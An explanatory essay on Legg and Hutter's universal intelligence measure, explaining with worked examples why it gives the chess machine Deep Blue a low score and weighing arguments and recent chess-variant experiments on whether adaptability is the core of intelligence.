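# Why a universal intelligence measure gives a chess machine a low score, and whether generality is the core of intelligence

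## What are the universal intelligence measure and Deep Blue?

Universal intelligence is a mathematical measure of machine intelligence that the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in stages between 2005 and 2007. It gives any agent a single score based on how well the agent does across an infinite range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions in return. Deep Blue is the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, used it as their example of a specialist, an agent that performs well only in one environment or a small family of them. A specialist scores very low on their measure because it performs poorly everywhere else.

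People who argue about this example often treat several questions as one. The first is what the formula implies, which is a matter of mathematics. The second is whether the formula captures intelligence, which depends on what we mean by the word. Two further questions are whether general systems are possible and whether they are any better than specialists.

### Deep Blue

Deep Blue grew out of a side project at Carnegie Mellon University, where graduate students including Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell built a chess computer called Deep Thought. It became the first program to beat a grandmaster in a tournament. IBM hired members of the group in late 1989. Campbell recalled in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that the company did so to find out whether the best players had something special that computers could not match for the foreseeable future.

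Deep Blue first met Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996, where it won the opening game but lost the match 4–2. It won the rematch 3.5–2.5 when Kasparov resigned the sixth and last game on 11 May 1997. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, no computer had beaten a reigning champion in a match under standard tournament time controls before. The time controls matter because even world-class players blunder when hurried. A computer had beaten a grandmaster in a five-minute game as early as 1977, but none did so at regulation speed until 1988. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) estimated Deep Blue's performance rating in the rematch at about 2875, against Kasparov's 2815, but added that six games were too few to take the figure very seriously.

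Deep Blue chose its moves by a method that Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. The program follows the possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on to some limit. An evaluation function then scores the position at the end of each line, roughly by how many pawns' worth one side is ahead. The program works backwards from these scores, taking the highest when it is to move and the lowest when its opponent is. A refinement called alpha-beta pruning saves most of the work, because once the program finds one reply good enough to rule out a move, it can skip the other replies to that move.

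Deep Blue's speed came from 480 custom chess chips attached to the 30 processors of an IBM supercomputer. It sustained a search speed of about 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions to do a chip's work on one position. In a search twelve plies deep (a ply is one move by one player), software on a single processor handled the first four plies, all 30 processors handled the next four, and the chips handled the last four. The chips therefore examined more than 99% of the positions. Where one side's moves forced the other's, the software followed the line much further, to about 40 plies.

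Hsu's team built the rules of chess into Deep Blue's circuits. The chip's move generator is an eight-by-eight grid of cells, one for each square of the board. Each cell stores which piece stands on its square and sends signals along the lines that piece attacks. Other circuits evaluate the position, using separate terms for features including king safety, pawn structure, pinned pieces and rooks on the seventh rank. After the 1996 defeat, the team put this kind of knowledge ahead of speed. They also made the weight of each positional feature adjustable from software so that they could correct weaknesses during a match.

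Much of the rest came from human players too. Grandmasters, chiefly Joel Benjamin, helped choose a library of opening moves and played practice games to find the machine's faults. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) also list a database of grandmaster games among the reasons for the victory. Machine learning contributed little; Campbell recalled that the methods of the time were too primitive to help much. People made the changes to Deep Blue's evaluation weights between games in 1997. In Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, Campbell explained that the team had also been allowed to patch the program between games in 1996 but had been wary of doing so without time for testing.

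Deep Blue ran on a general-purpose supercomputer, and IBM could have run other software on it. Adapting the chess system to a different game would have required a new move generator, a new evaluation function and a new opening library. Because the last plies of every search ran in hardware, that would in practice have meant designing a new chip or giving up most of the speed. The designers did leave a connection on the chip through which an outside circuit could recognise new features of a position and alter the chip's operations, though they did not use it against Kasparov. Hsu ends his article by suggesting that the skills the engineers used to create Deep Blue could conquer other games, with shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) as a prime candidate and Go perhaps well out of reach.

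Legg and Hutter write that if the rules of chess were changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had done significant work on it. They report no experiment, but their claim about Deep Blue fits Hsu's description of its wiring.

### Agents, environments and rewards

The measure first appeared in a two-page paper for the 2005 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) gave the full formula and used Deep Blue as the example of a very specialised agent. They kept both in their 2007 paper and defended them at much greater length.

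The universal intelligence measure starts from a sentence distilled from psychologists' definitions of human intelligence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Its mathematical definition formalizes each part of this sentence in turn.

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. The reward is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's situation is at that moment. Legg and Hutter need it because they want to test agents that have no language. A tester cannot explain a task to a dog or a simple program, but can reward it for doing the right thing, as animal trainers do. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but what earns the reward differs between environments, so the environment in effect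 sets the task.

The Greek letter π (pi) stands for the agent, defined formally as a rule that gives the probability of each possible action based on everything that has happened so far. The definition doesn't specify how the agent works inside, so π could be a learning program, a fixed list of responses or a person pressing buttons. The letter μ (mu) stands for the environment, a rule of the same kind that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.

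Legg and Hutter illustrate this with their Two Coins Game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before the coins settle, the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 will land heads. The player wins both coins for a correct guess and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, how the coins fall is the observation, and the dollar or lack of one is the reward. The environment is everything else, including the coins, the tossing and the payout rule.

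With two fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is to guess 1 in every round. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up in 81% of rounds and one head in only 18%. This is formally a different environment, though the player sees the same table and coins. A player who keeps guessing 1 will now lose most rounds, while one who keeps a count will eventually notice the bias and switch to 2.

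### Value: success in one environment

To compare two agents in the same environment, we need to turn a long series of rewards into one number, and which agent scores higher can depend on how much we care about the distant future. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to get a reward of 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then gets 1.0 every time. After 100 rounds, the first has collected about 90 and the second 36. After 1,000 rounds, the second is ahead by 936 to about 900.

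The usual remedy in the study of learning machines is to discount, which means multiplying each later reward by a further factor slightly below 1. Legg and Hutter reject this for their purpose. Any fixed discount rate amounts to a limit on how far ahead the agent should look, and for every such limit there is some task that needs a longer view (five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe and not for chess). They also want one definition of intelligence, and a discount rate would leave them with a whole family of definitions, one for each rate. So they put the condition on the environments instead, and admit only those in which the rewards can never add up to more than 1. An agent's value in an environment is then simply the total reward it can expect there:

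V(π, μ) = expected value of (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

Here r₁ is the reward in the first round, r₂ the reward in the second, and so on. "Expected" means averaged over all the ways the interaction could go, weighted by their probabilities. The Two Coins Game breaks the condition because the total winnings can grow without limit. This is easily fixed by shrinking the prize each round, as Legg and Hutter do in other examples, to a half in the first round, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on. A player who always guesses 1 then has a value of 0.5 with fair coins and 0.18 with the biased ones.

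### Which environments count, and for how much

Legg and Hutter interpret a "wide range of environments" as broadly as they think reasonable. They include every computable environment, meaning those whose probabilities a program can calculate, provided that it respects the limit on total reward. They call this set E. It leaves out environments that have no finite description and that no computer could ever run. Environments in E can involve chance, because a very short program can state the odds of future coin tosses even though no program can produce the actual results. Chess is in E, and so is the Two Coins Game at every bias that a program can compute.

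E is infinite, so the measure can't be a plain average and has to give some environments more weight than others. If every environment had the same positive weight, however small, the weights would add up to infinity, and if every weight were zero, every agent would score zero.

That argument does not settle which ones, so Legg and Hutter turn to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They illustrate it with a familiar kind of intelligence-test question: what number comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Nearly everyone says 10, on the rule that the number in position k is 2k. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8, and its fifth number is 58. The formula can be rewritten as 2k + 2(k−1)(k−2)(k−3)(k−4), where the second part is zero for each of the first four positions. Multiplying that part by different numbers produces infinitely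 many rules that fit the data but give different fifth numbers. We mark 10 as correct because its rule is simpler.

Like the person taking the test, an agent in an unfamiliar environment has seen a limited history that fits many hypotheses, and it has to act on some of them. Legg and Hutter want the measure to reward using Occam's razor on average, though they accept that the razor will sometimes fail. They imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player keeps the note by answering yes and loses it by answering no. By the thirteenth note any sensible player has settled on yes, but in that round, unknown to the player, anyone who answers yes is shot. Someone too dim to have spotted the pattern might say no and live, but that would be luck, and a measure of intelligence should not be designed to reward it. If the measure gives simple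 environments more weight, an agent that bets on simple patterns will score higher overall.

The universal intelligence measure uses Kolmogorov complexity, written K, to measure simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A long string of random digits has a high K because usually no program that prints it is much shorter than the string itself. Program length depends on the computer that runs the program, so the definition has to specify a computer, called the reference machine. The choice of reference machine can affect how two agents rank. For an environment μ, K(μ) is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes the environment's rules.

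K measures how complex an environment is, which need not match how hard it is to do well there. Legg and Hutter describe an environment with an intricate structure that always gives the maximum reward, whatever the agent does. Its K is high, but an agent that does nothing does perfectly there.

Each environment μ has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), so every additional bit of program length halves the weight. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another counts for about a thousandth as much. The weight halves because each bit has two possible states, so each additional bit makes any particular program half as probable.

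### The formula

With these parts in place, the universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the name of the measure, and Υ(π) is the score of the agent π. The sign Σ means "add up". For each environment μ in the set E, we multiply V(π, μ), the total reward the agent can expect there, by the weight 2^(−K(μ)), which is larger for simpler environments, and then add up the results. V corresponds to the "ability to achieve goals" in the original sentence, and the sum over E corresponds to the "wide range of environments". Only the weights are not mentioned in that sentence.

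AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Hutter, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with the history so far, and picks the action with the greatest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity (K), which is uncomputable.

Υ has the same limitation. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this and say that they are offering a definition of intelligence, not a test. They compare it with defining a random sequence as one that has no regularity. We can never check a sequence for every possible regularity, but if we defined randomness as passing a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. They think it better to define the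 concept cleanly and then look for good approximations. For example, they suggest generating environment programs at random, running the agent in each, and weighting its results by the programs' lengths. In the 2006 report they also propose replacing K with a computable measure that accounts for both a program's length and its running time.

Legg and Hutter do not run such a test on any machine in either paper. They rank particular agents, including Deep Blue, by reasoning about which environments each could exploit and how much weight those environments carry.

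## Why does Deep Blue score low on the measure?

Legg and Hutter make their case about Deep Blue in a single paragraph. It has four steps:

1. Deep Blue plays chess superbly, so its value in the chess environment is very high.
2. Chess is complex, so its weight, 2^(−K(chess)), is small.
3. Deep Blue only plays chess, so its value in every other environment is low.
4. Deep Blue's one high value therefore has a tiny weight and its other values are low, so the weighted sum is very low.

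The conclusion depends on both step 2 and step 3, because Deep Blue would score well if either chess carried most of the weight or the machine did well in most other environments. Step 1 shows how little superb play helps, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it, since a machine that lost every game of chess and failed everywhere else would also score low.

Step 3 needs a small correction, because some environments are chess with a minor change, such as a rule that a drawn game counts as a win for Black, and Deep Blue would play many of these well without modification. But a program for such a game has to contain the rules of chess as well as the change, so it is longer than the program for chess and the game has less weight. Together, these variants weigh roughly as much as chess itself, which is still very little.

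### Two separate penalties

Deep Blue scores low because it is good at only one thing (the narrowness penalty) and that thing is complicated (the complexity penalty). An example with four environments illustrates both penalties. Three are very simple, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The fourth is chess, with a weight of 2^(−20), or about one millionth. A chess specialist plays chess perfectly and earns 0.5 in each simple environment by luck. A plain learner picks up the simple environments quickly and is mediocre at chess.

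| Environment | Weight | Value for the chess specialist | Value for the plain learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple environment A | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Simple environment B | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Simple environment C | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Chess | 2^(−20) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| **Score** | | **about 0.4375** | **about 0.7875** |

Chess adds about a millionth to the specialist's score and half a millionth to the learner's. A value of 0.5 at chess is too high for a plain learner, but setting it to zero would not visibly change the table. The weight of 2^(−20) is also too high, because 20 bits hold only two and a half characters of ordinary text, too few to write down the rules of chess.

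A specialist that has mastered environment A instead of chess, and still earns 0.5 everywhere else, scores about 0.6875. This agent is just as narrow as the chess specialist, but it avoids the complexity penalty because its speciality is simple. Mastering A adds 0.25 to its score compared with luck, about half a million times what mastering chess adds. The A specialist still scores below the learner because its narrowness limits it to 0.5 in every other environment.

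We can also remove only the complexity penalty, so that all four environments count equally. The chess specialist would then average 0.625 and the learner 0.8, so narrowness alone is enough to put the learner ahead here. The narrowness penalty comes from summing over every computable environment. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) point out in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* that the same formula can be used as a measure over a smaller set. If the set contained only chess, a perfect chess specialist would get the top score.

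A specialist can't raise its score much by adding more specialities of the same kind. Mastering a thousand games as complex as chess would raise an agent's score only about 0.0005 above luck. The measure adds up the weights of the environments an agent can handle, rather than counting them, and a few very simple environments hold most of the weight. Legg and Hutter note, when they discuss how to approximate the score, that the short programs contribute by far the most to the sum.

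Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proves that the reward an agent earns in a single deterministic environment can't be a fair measure of its intelligence, however well the environment is designed. This rules out replacing the sum with one such environment, whether chess or something harder.

### The table-keeping learner

Legg and Hutter describe a series of simple agents to show that their measure ranks agents sensibly. The weakest, π-rand, picks its actions at random. They consider it the least intelligent agent apart from those that try to do badly.

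The next agent, π-basic, keeps a table. Each row pairs an observation with an action and records the average reward that followed. When an observation comes up again, π-basic takes the action with the best average 90% of the time and a random action the other 10%, which gives it a chance to find something better. Suppose a light shows red or green, and pressing the left button earns a reward on red while pressing the right one earns a reward on green. π-basic will soon have four rows and will press the correct button nearly every time. It starts with no information about lights or buttons, and it never plans more than one step ahead.

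Legg and Hutter argue that π-basic beats π-rand in almost every environment, because most environments have some regularity that such a table can exploit. They also claim that π-basic outscores Deep Blue, because Deep Blue will miss even trivial regularities in some of the most basic environments. This claim is new in the 2007 paper, as the 2006 report compares π-basic only with π-rand. Legg and Hutter find the ranking reasonable because they want to measure general intelligence, but some readers take it as a reason to reject the measure.

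Two other agents fix faults in π-basic. One environment has two actions, up and down, and rewards the agent only when its action differs from the one before. The best policy is to alternate, but π-basic can't learn this because its table has no record of its previous action. An agent called π-2back can learn it because its table covers the last two rounds.

The other environment is a playground slide. In each round at the bottom, the agent can rest for a small reward or climb for no reward. After climbing, it slides down in the next round and receives 16 times the reward that resting would have given in that round. All rewards halve each round. An agent that always rests earns 1/16 in total, while one that keeps climbing and sliding earns 1/3. Both π-basic and π-2back stay at the bottom, apart from the occasional random climb, because they consider only the next reward. The agent π-2forward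 learns to climb because it adds up its estimates of the next two rewards.

### Why the ranking is not a proof

Legg and Hutter argue for these rankings informally. They say that one agent does better than another "in general" or in "almost all" environments and conclude that its weighted sum must be higher. This conclusion is plausible but doesn't follow, because an agent can do better in almost every environment and still score lower if it does worse in the few that carry most of the weight.

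Luck could produce this result. Suppose each of the three simple environments in the table has two buttons, only one of which ever gives a reward. An agent that always presses the same button scores either 1 or 0 in each environment, and the table's 0.5 is an average over cases like these. If its button is the right one in all three, the agent scores 0.875 and beats the plain learner's 0.7875, but if it is the wrong one in all three, the agent scores nothing outside chess. To prove that π-basic outscores Deep Blue, someone would have to show that the simplest environments don't happen to reward whatever Deep Blue does in them.

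Learning also takes time, and because total reward is capped, an environment can give out much of it before the agent has learned. Suppose pressing the left button earns a reward and pressing the right one doesn't, and the rewards in successive rounds are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Half of the total available reward depends on the first press. If π-basic guesses until it first gets a reward, its value is 0.65, only a little above the 0.5 that π-rand can expect. If the environment spreads the same total evenly over a thousand rounds, π-basic earns about 0.95. Both environments have short programs, so how far a learner outscores an agent that doesn't learn depends on how many of the simple environments spread their rewards over many rounds.

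A bigger table makes this problem worse because it takes longer to fill. π-2back can adapt to anything π-basic can, as Legg and Hutter argue, but it may adapt more slowly.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tested some of this. They generated random programs in a tiny programming language with eight basic symbols, treated each program as an environment, and averaged each agent's rewards over about 10,000 of them. Short programs turn up more often in such a sample, so the sampling already applies the weights. They replaced the cap on total reward with trials of a fixed length.

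The agent closest to π-basic, called Freq, tracks the average reward for each action but ignores what it observes. In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents finished in the order that Legg and Veness expected. The random agent scored zero, Freq scored higher, several standard learning methods scored higher still, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, scored highest. In shorter trials every learner's score fell, and MC-AIXI no longer scored highest because it had the richest model of the world and took the longest to learn it.

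Legg and Veness did not test a chess machine, and their sample of environments probably would not have included chess. Even if chess had a weight as high as 2^(−20), the chance of it appearing among 10,000 random environments would be about one in a hundred.

### What Deep Blue does away from the chessboard

The formula depends on what an agent does in every environment, but Deep Blue is defined only for chess. Legg and Hutter don't say what Deep Blue would send back if an environment sent it a red light or a number.

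We could fill the gap in several ways. Deep Blue might send nothing, which we would naturally treat as the same default action every time. It might pick an action at random whenever the input makes no sense. Or an engineer could match each possible input to a chess move, and each of Deep Blue's replies to an action that the environment accepts. Deep Blue would then be playing a garbled game of chess while the environment rewarded something else.

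In all these versions, Deep Blue doesn't respond to rewards, because it has no input for them and its evaluation function stays the same throughout a game. The engineers did adjust the function between games in 1997, so if we counted them as part of the agent, it would respond to its results. But then we would be measuring Deep Blue together with its engineers, who could have reprogrammed it for almost anything.

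### How low is "low"?

In 2007 Legg and Hutter wrote that Deep Blue's value outside chess "will be low". The 2006 wording, "low relative to other agents", is more accurate, because some environments give every agent, including Deep Blue, the maximum reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call this kind of environment heaven, and call one that gives every agent no reward hell. Because both are computable, no agent can score exactly 0 or exactly 1.

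The lowest possible score belongs to a version of AIXI that tries to earn as little reward as possible, not to a random agent. Leike and Hutter observe that scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high. An agent needs to understand an environment to fail in it reliably. They suggest that 1/2 is the natural score for a random agent, given suitable weights.

Deep Blue therefore scores close to an agent that ignores what it observes. In the worked example, the chess specialist gets 0.4375. An agent that tossed a coin for every action and earned 0.5 everywhere would get the same score, to within a millionth, so 0.4375 is low even if it doesn't look it on a scale from 0 to 1.

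A later version of the measure sets this baseline at zero and removes the problem of luck. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) lets rewards run from −1 to 1, so that environments can also punish. Every environment then has a twin with all its rewards reversed. If pressing left gives a reward of 0.3 in one, it gives −0.3 in the other. The paper shows how to adapt a reference machine so that twins always have the same complexity and therefore the same weight. Every program starts with a keyword that determines whether the machine reverses the rewards.

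On a machine like this, an agent that ignores rewards scores exactly 0. It can't tell the twins apart, so it behaves the same way in both and loses in one whatever it gains in the other. Alexander and Hutter give the example of an agent that just repeats one action.

They don't discuss Deep Blue, but their theorem applies to it, and cancels the score it earns from chess as well as any it gets by luck. The twin of chess rewards losing and punishes winning. A human player would notice this after a game or two and start losing on purpose, while Deep Blue would keep winning and being punished. Its total would be 0 even on a symmetric machine that made chess the simplest environment. Anyone who thinks a chess machine should be judged only on chess that rewards winning will reject the twin, and with it the result. But for those who accept the twin, the theorem proves that Deep Blue scores low,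 which Legg and Hutter only argued informally.

The claim that π-basic outscores Deep Blue also requires π-basic to score above 0, which Alexander and Hutter don't show. The best evidence that it does is an experiment by Legg and Veness. The first bit of each of their programs determined whether to reverse the rewards, so any agent that ignored rewards would have averaged zero. Freq scored above zero. This result supports the ranking better than the original argument does, although the experiment used a single reference machine and Freq differs slightly from π-basic.

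### Which environment is chess?

The environment in chess includes the opponent, so there is a different chess environment for every possible opponent, each with its own complexity and weight. Steps 1 and 2 treat chess as a single environment. Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, includes the opponent in the environment. The agent is one player, and the environment makes the other player's moves and then gives the result. The agent gets no reward until the game ends, when it receives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.

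An opponent that picks legal moves at random adds very little to the length of the program, and Deep Blue would beat it practically every time, as would most people who know the game. Simulating Kasparov makes the program enormously longer, because it has to reproduce what he knew about chess. The environment closest to the 1997 match therefore has far less weight than chess against a random mover, so Deep Blue's most famous achievement adds almost nothing to its score, even compared with other chess environments.

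A perfect opponent also has a short program. Chess is finite because the rules on repeated positions and on fifty moves without progress end every game. According to *An Information Theoretic Analysis of Decision in Computer Chess* (2011), Zermelo proved that either one of the players can force a win or both can force a draw, though nobody had worked out which. A program can find perfect moves by searching as Deep Blue does, but without a depth limit. Hutter writes such a player as a single line of mathematics. No computer could finish the calculation in any reasonable time, but K measures only the length of the program.

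Deep Blue might do badly against a perfect player, because it usually looked about twelve plies ahead and a single losing move would lose the game. If perfect play leads to a draw, a draw is the best any agent can do, and Deep Blue would have to avoid every losing move to get one. Step 1 is therefore safe against a random mover, true by a narrow margin against Kasparov, and doubtful against the perfect player. The conclusion doesn't depend on step 1, because the results of these games change only the chess part of the sum, which is a millionth in the worked example.

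Deep Blue's method also has a weakness against imperfect opponents, because it assumes that they will always find the best reply. Hutter points out that this policy is right only against players who do. If an opponent keeps falling for the same trap, an agent that notices can earn more by setting it, even when the trap would be a mistake against a stronger player. Deep Blue had no way to notice such patterns, so a learner could in principle outscore it after enough games, even in some chess environments.

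It is odd to call the perfect player simple. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2006 that we wouldn't normally call a short program simple if it took an enormous time to run. They proposed a replacement for K that also counts running time, and under it the perfect player would lose nearly all its weight. A practical test has to exclude the perfect player altogether. Legg and Veness discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 steps of computation to respond to an action, and a perfect chess player would exceed that limit on its first move.

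## What are the arguments for making adaptability the core of intelligence?

Deep Blue's low score is evidence of low intelligence only if the formula that produced it measures intelligence. Four arguments support the idea behind the formula. They start from how experts use the word "intelligence", what happens when the rules of a game change, a passage in Descartes, and the power that versatility has given humans. Some of them support adaptability, the ability to come to perform well in environments for which an agent was not prepared, while others support breadth, the range of environments in which an agent performs well, however it acquired the ability.

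### How experts use the word

Legg and Hutter take their informal definition from ten definitions of human intelligence, nine by individual psychologists and one by the American Psychological Association. They argue that people who study intelligence largely agree on what it is, and that a definition for machines should keep the points of agreement and drop whatever is specific to humans.

Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, wrote of "the faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances". W. F. Dearborn called intelligence the capacity to learn or to profit by experience, and W. V. Bingham called it the ability to solve new problems. Legg and Hutter find three features in definitions like these. The first is that the individual interacts with an environment. The second is that it can succeed or fail there, which implies a goal. The third is that it has to learn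 and adapt, which implies that it doesn't fully know the environment in advance. They infer from the third feature that intelligence must cover a range of possibilities, since nobody can say beforehand which ones the individual will face.

That inference moves from adaptability to breadth, but the ten definitions support adaptability much better. Seven of them mention learning, adapting or new problems. Only one, from a 2003 interview with Dean Simonton, mentions a wide range of environments. Yet the sentence that Legg and Hutter distilled from the ten mentions the range and leaves out learning. Their formula still rewards learning, because environments that look the same at first can reward different actions, as the fair and biased versions of the Two Coins Game do, and an agent that can't learn will do badly in one or the other.

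However, Legg and Hutter picked the ten definitions themselves and introduced them as taking, in their view, "a similar perspective", so the agreement among the ten is not much evidence that experts agree. Their own paper also quotes AI researchers who emphasise difficulty rather than range. Marvin Minsky defined intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems, and Ben Goertzel as achieving complex goals in complex environments. J. A. Horst distinguished two kinds of intelligence, one of which is successful performance in a complicated environment. Deep Blue looks much better by these definitions, because chess is hard and complicated and none of the three plainly requires competence at anything else. Legg and Hutter's formula, by contrast, gives less weight to more complex environments.

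Legg and Hutter say that Lewis Terman's definition of intelligence, the ability to think abstractly, only moves the problem to defining abstract thinking. V. A. C. Henmon included knowledge in his definition, and they ask whether a library would then be intelligent. Their answer to Goertzel is weaker. He claimed that an AI system he was developing could, with enough resources, do arbitrarily well on the ranking of agents from which their measure derives, so they presume he sees no serious conflict between his definition and theirs. But he could expect his system to do well on the ranking without regarding the ranking as a definition of intelligence.

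Definitions outside the ten better support Legg and Hutter's emphasis on learning and range. They quote a statement signed by 52 experts that calls intelligence a very general mental capability and includes learning quickly and learning from experience. Among the definitions written for machines, David Fogel's refers to meeting goals in a range of environments and Hassan Masum's to doing well at a broad range of tasks. So the emphasis is not just a product of how Legg and Hutter chose the ten. But it is still their own judgement that learning and range are the essence of intelligence and that hard problems are secondary.

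Another problem is that the psychologists were defining intelligence in people. Legg and Hutter object to giving machines human IQ tests, which are designed on the assumption that the test-taker isn't just a collection of programs written to answer IQ questions. That assumption is safe for a human, or even an ape, but not for a computer. The same objection applies to the psychologists' definitions. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others (the correlation behind the g factor), so psychologists rarely had to decide whether something brilliant at chess and helpless at everything else was intelligent. Their usage is good evidence that adaptability matters to intelligence in humans, but it doesn't settle whether Deep Blue is intelligent.

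### What happens when the rules change

Legg and Hutter claim that Kasparov would adapt to a change in the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would need rebuilding. This suggests another argument for adaptability. Two players can make the same good moves even if one understands something that applies beyond the present rules and the other has a design that fits only those rules. Changing the rules would reveal the difference. If we think Kasparov's way of playing well is the intelligent one, then intelligence consists of the abilities that still work after the rules change.

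Nobody tried this on Deep Blue, but what Legg and Hutter said would happen to it has happened to Stockfish, currently the strongest chess engine. In a variant called Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing every white piece. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, wanted an engine to play against in Horde but could not use Stockfish, because it plays for checkmate and there is no white king to mate. They used Fairy-Stockfish instead, a version with built-in support for chess variants.

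The changed-rules argument favours flexibility within a domain, but Legg and Hutter need an argument for competence across domains, which it doesn't directly address. A machine that could learn any variant of chess and do nothing else would pass the changed-rules test as well as Kasparov would. Its score on their measure would hardly rise, because chess variants carry so little weight.

The General Game Playing competition, which Michael Genesereth's group at Stanford launched in 2005, requires more flexibility than a chess variant does. The organisers write the rules of each game in a formal logical language and send them to the competing programs just before play begins. The programs have a short time to analyse the rules and then a fixed time for each move. The programmers don't know in advance whether the game will be similar to chess, a puzzle for one player or something the organisers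 have invented, so they can't supply an opening library or an evaluation function designed for it. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won several of the contests without either, by simulating many games from the current position and favouring moves that tended to lead to good results.

Deep Blue could not have entered the competition, because it had no way to take in a set of rules. But a winning program is given the rules and can work out the consequences of each move from them, while Legg and Hutter's agents have to discover what the game is from their rewards. A program that can play a thousand games from their written rules might do badly in the Two Coins Game if nobody described the payouts.

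#### Rearranging the pieces

Most recent experiments make a smaller change, altering the position but not how the pieces move. Chess players had the idea long before computers. According to *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025), a Dutch enthusiast, Philip Julius van Zuylen van Nijevelt, proposed random starting positions in 1792 to restore creative play. Bobby Fischer, the former world champion, introduced the modern version in 1996. It shuffles the pieces behind the pawns into one of 960 arrangements, so that players can't rely on memorised openings.

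This doesn't obviously favour humans. In MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that Fischer's version makes memorised openings nearly worthless for both people and machines, so the advantage goes to whichever relies less on rote memory. Deep Blue would have lost its opening library, but it calculated moves from the current position, so it could probably have played on with little change beyond the castling rule. Kasparov had already tried to get Deep Blue out of its opening book during their match. The Independent called the attempt ill-conceived and one of the reasons he struggled.

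The question is more pressing for language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, because they have read so much about ordinary chess. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) told models to imagine that the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares, then asked whether a four-move opening was legal. A model that really applies the rules should do about as well as from the normal position. They also asked where the knights and bishops now stood, to check that the model had understood the change. Chess was one of eleven tasks, each with a familiar version and an altered one. GPT-4 and the other models of the time did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the familiar ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures that didn't transfer.

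Mészáros and colleagues tested a network that learned only chess. They trained it to copy Stockfish's preferred move in more than 500 million positions from ordinary games. The network picks a move from the current board without searching ahead, and nothing in the program prevents illegal moves. They entered it in three tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish (or Fairy-Stockfish, for the variant Horde) and let it play people and programs on the website Lichess.

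| Game | Legal moves in the tournament | Place among six players | Lichess rating | Share of Lichess players it outranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.92% | 3rd | 1550 | 48.5% |
| Chess960 | 99.36% | 5th | 1571 | 42.9% |
| Horde | 95.96% | 6th | 1178 | 8.4% |

The network's playing strength declined much more than its ability to follow the rules. In Chess960, it fell two places against the engines but played at the same level as before on Lichess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position, while many human players, like the network, can no longer use their memorised openings. If they are right, Dennett's doubt was justified.

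The Horde result was stranger, because the network did better on the side whose goal had changed. It won 76 of its 250 games as Black, even though it hadn't been given Black's new goal, and only 31 of 250 as White, who still had to give checkmate. Capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess and is also how Black wins in Horde, so some of this success probably came from playing as it would in ordinary chess.

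Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested language models on three sets of 500 chess positions, all governed by the same rules. The familiar positions had each occurred at least a thousand times in a database of master games. To make the unusual ones, they played ten random moves for each side and discarded any position that appeared in the database. For the third set, they put the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, which produces legal positions that would hardly ever come up in a real game.

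With reasoning set to the lowest level available, Google's Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 0.2% of the familiar positions, 8.2% of the unusual ones and 51.6% of the random ones. The figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. Claude's figures include some formatting errors, because Pleiss and colleagues counted any answer they couldn't read as an illegal move, and 14.4% of Claude's answers overall were not in valid notation. But they found the same pattern when they read the moves in a second notation that the models also supplied.

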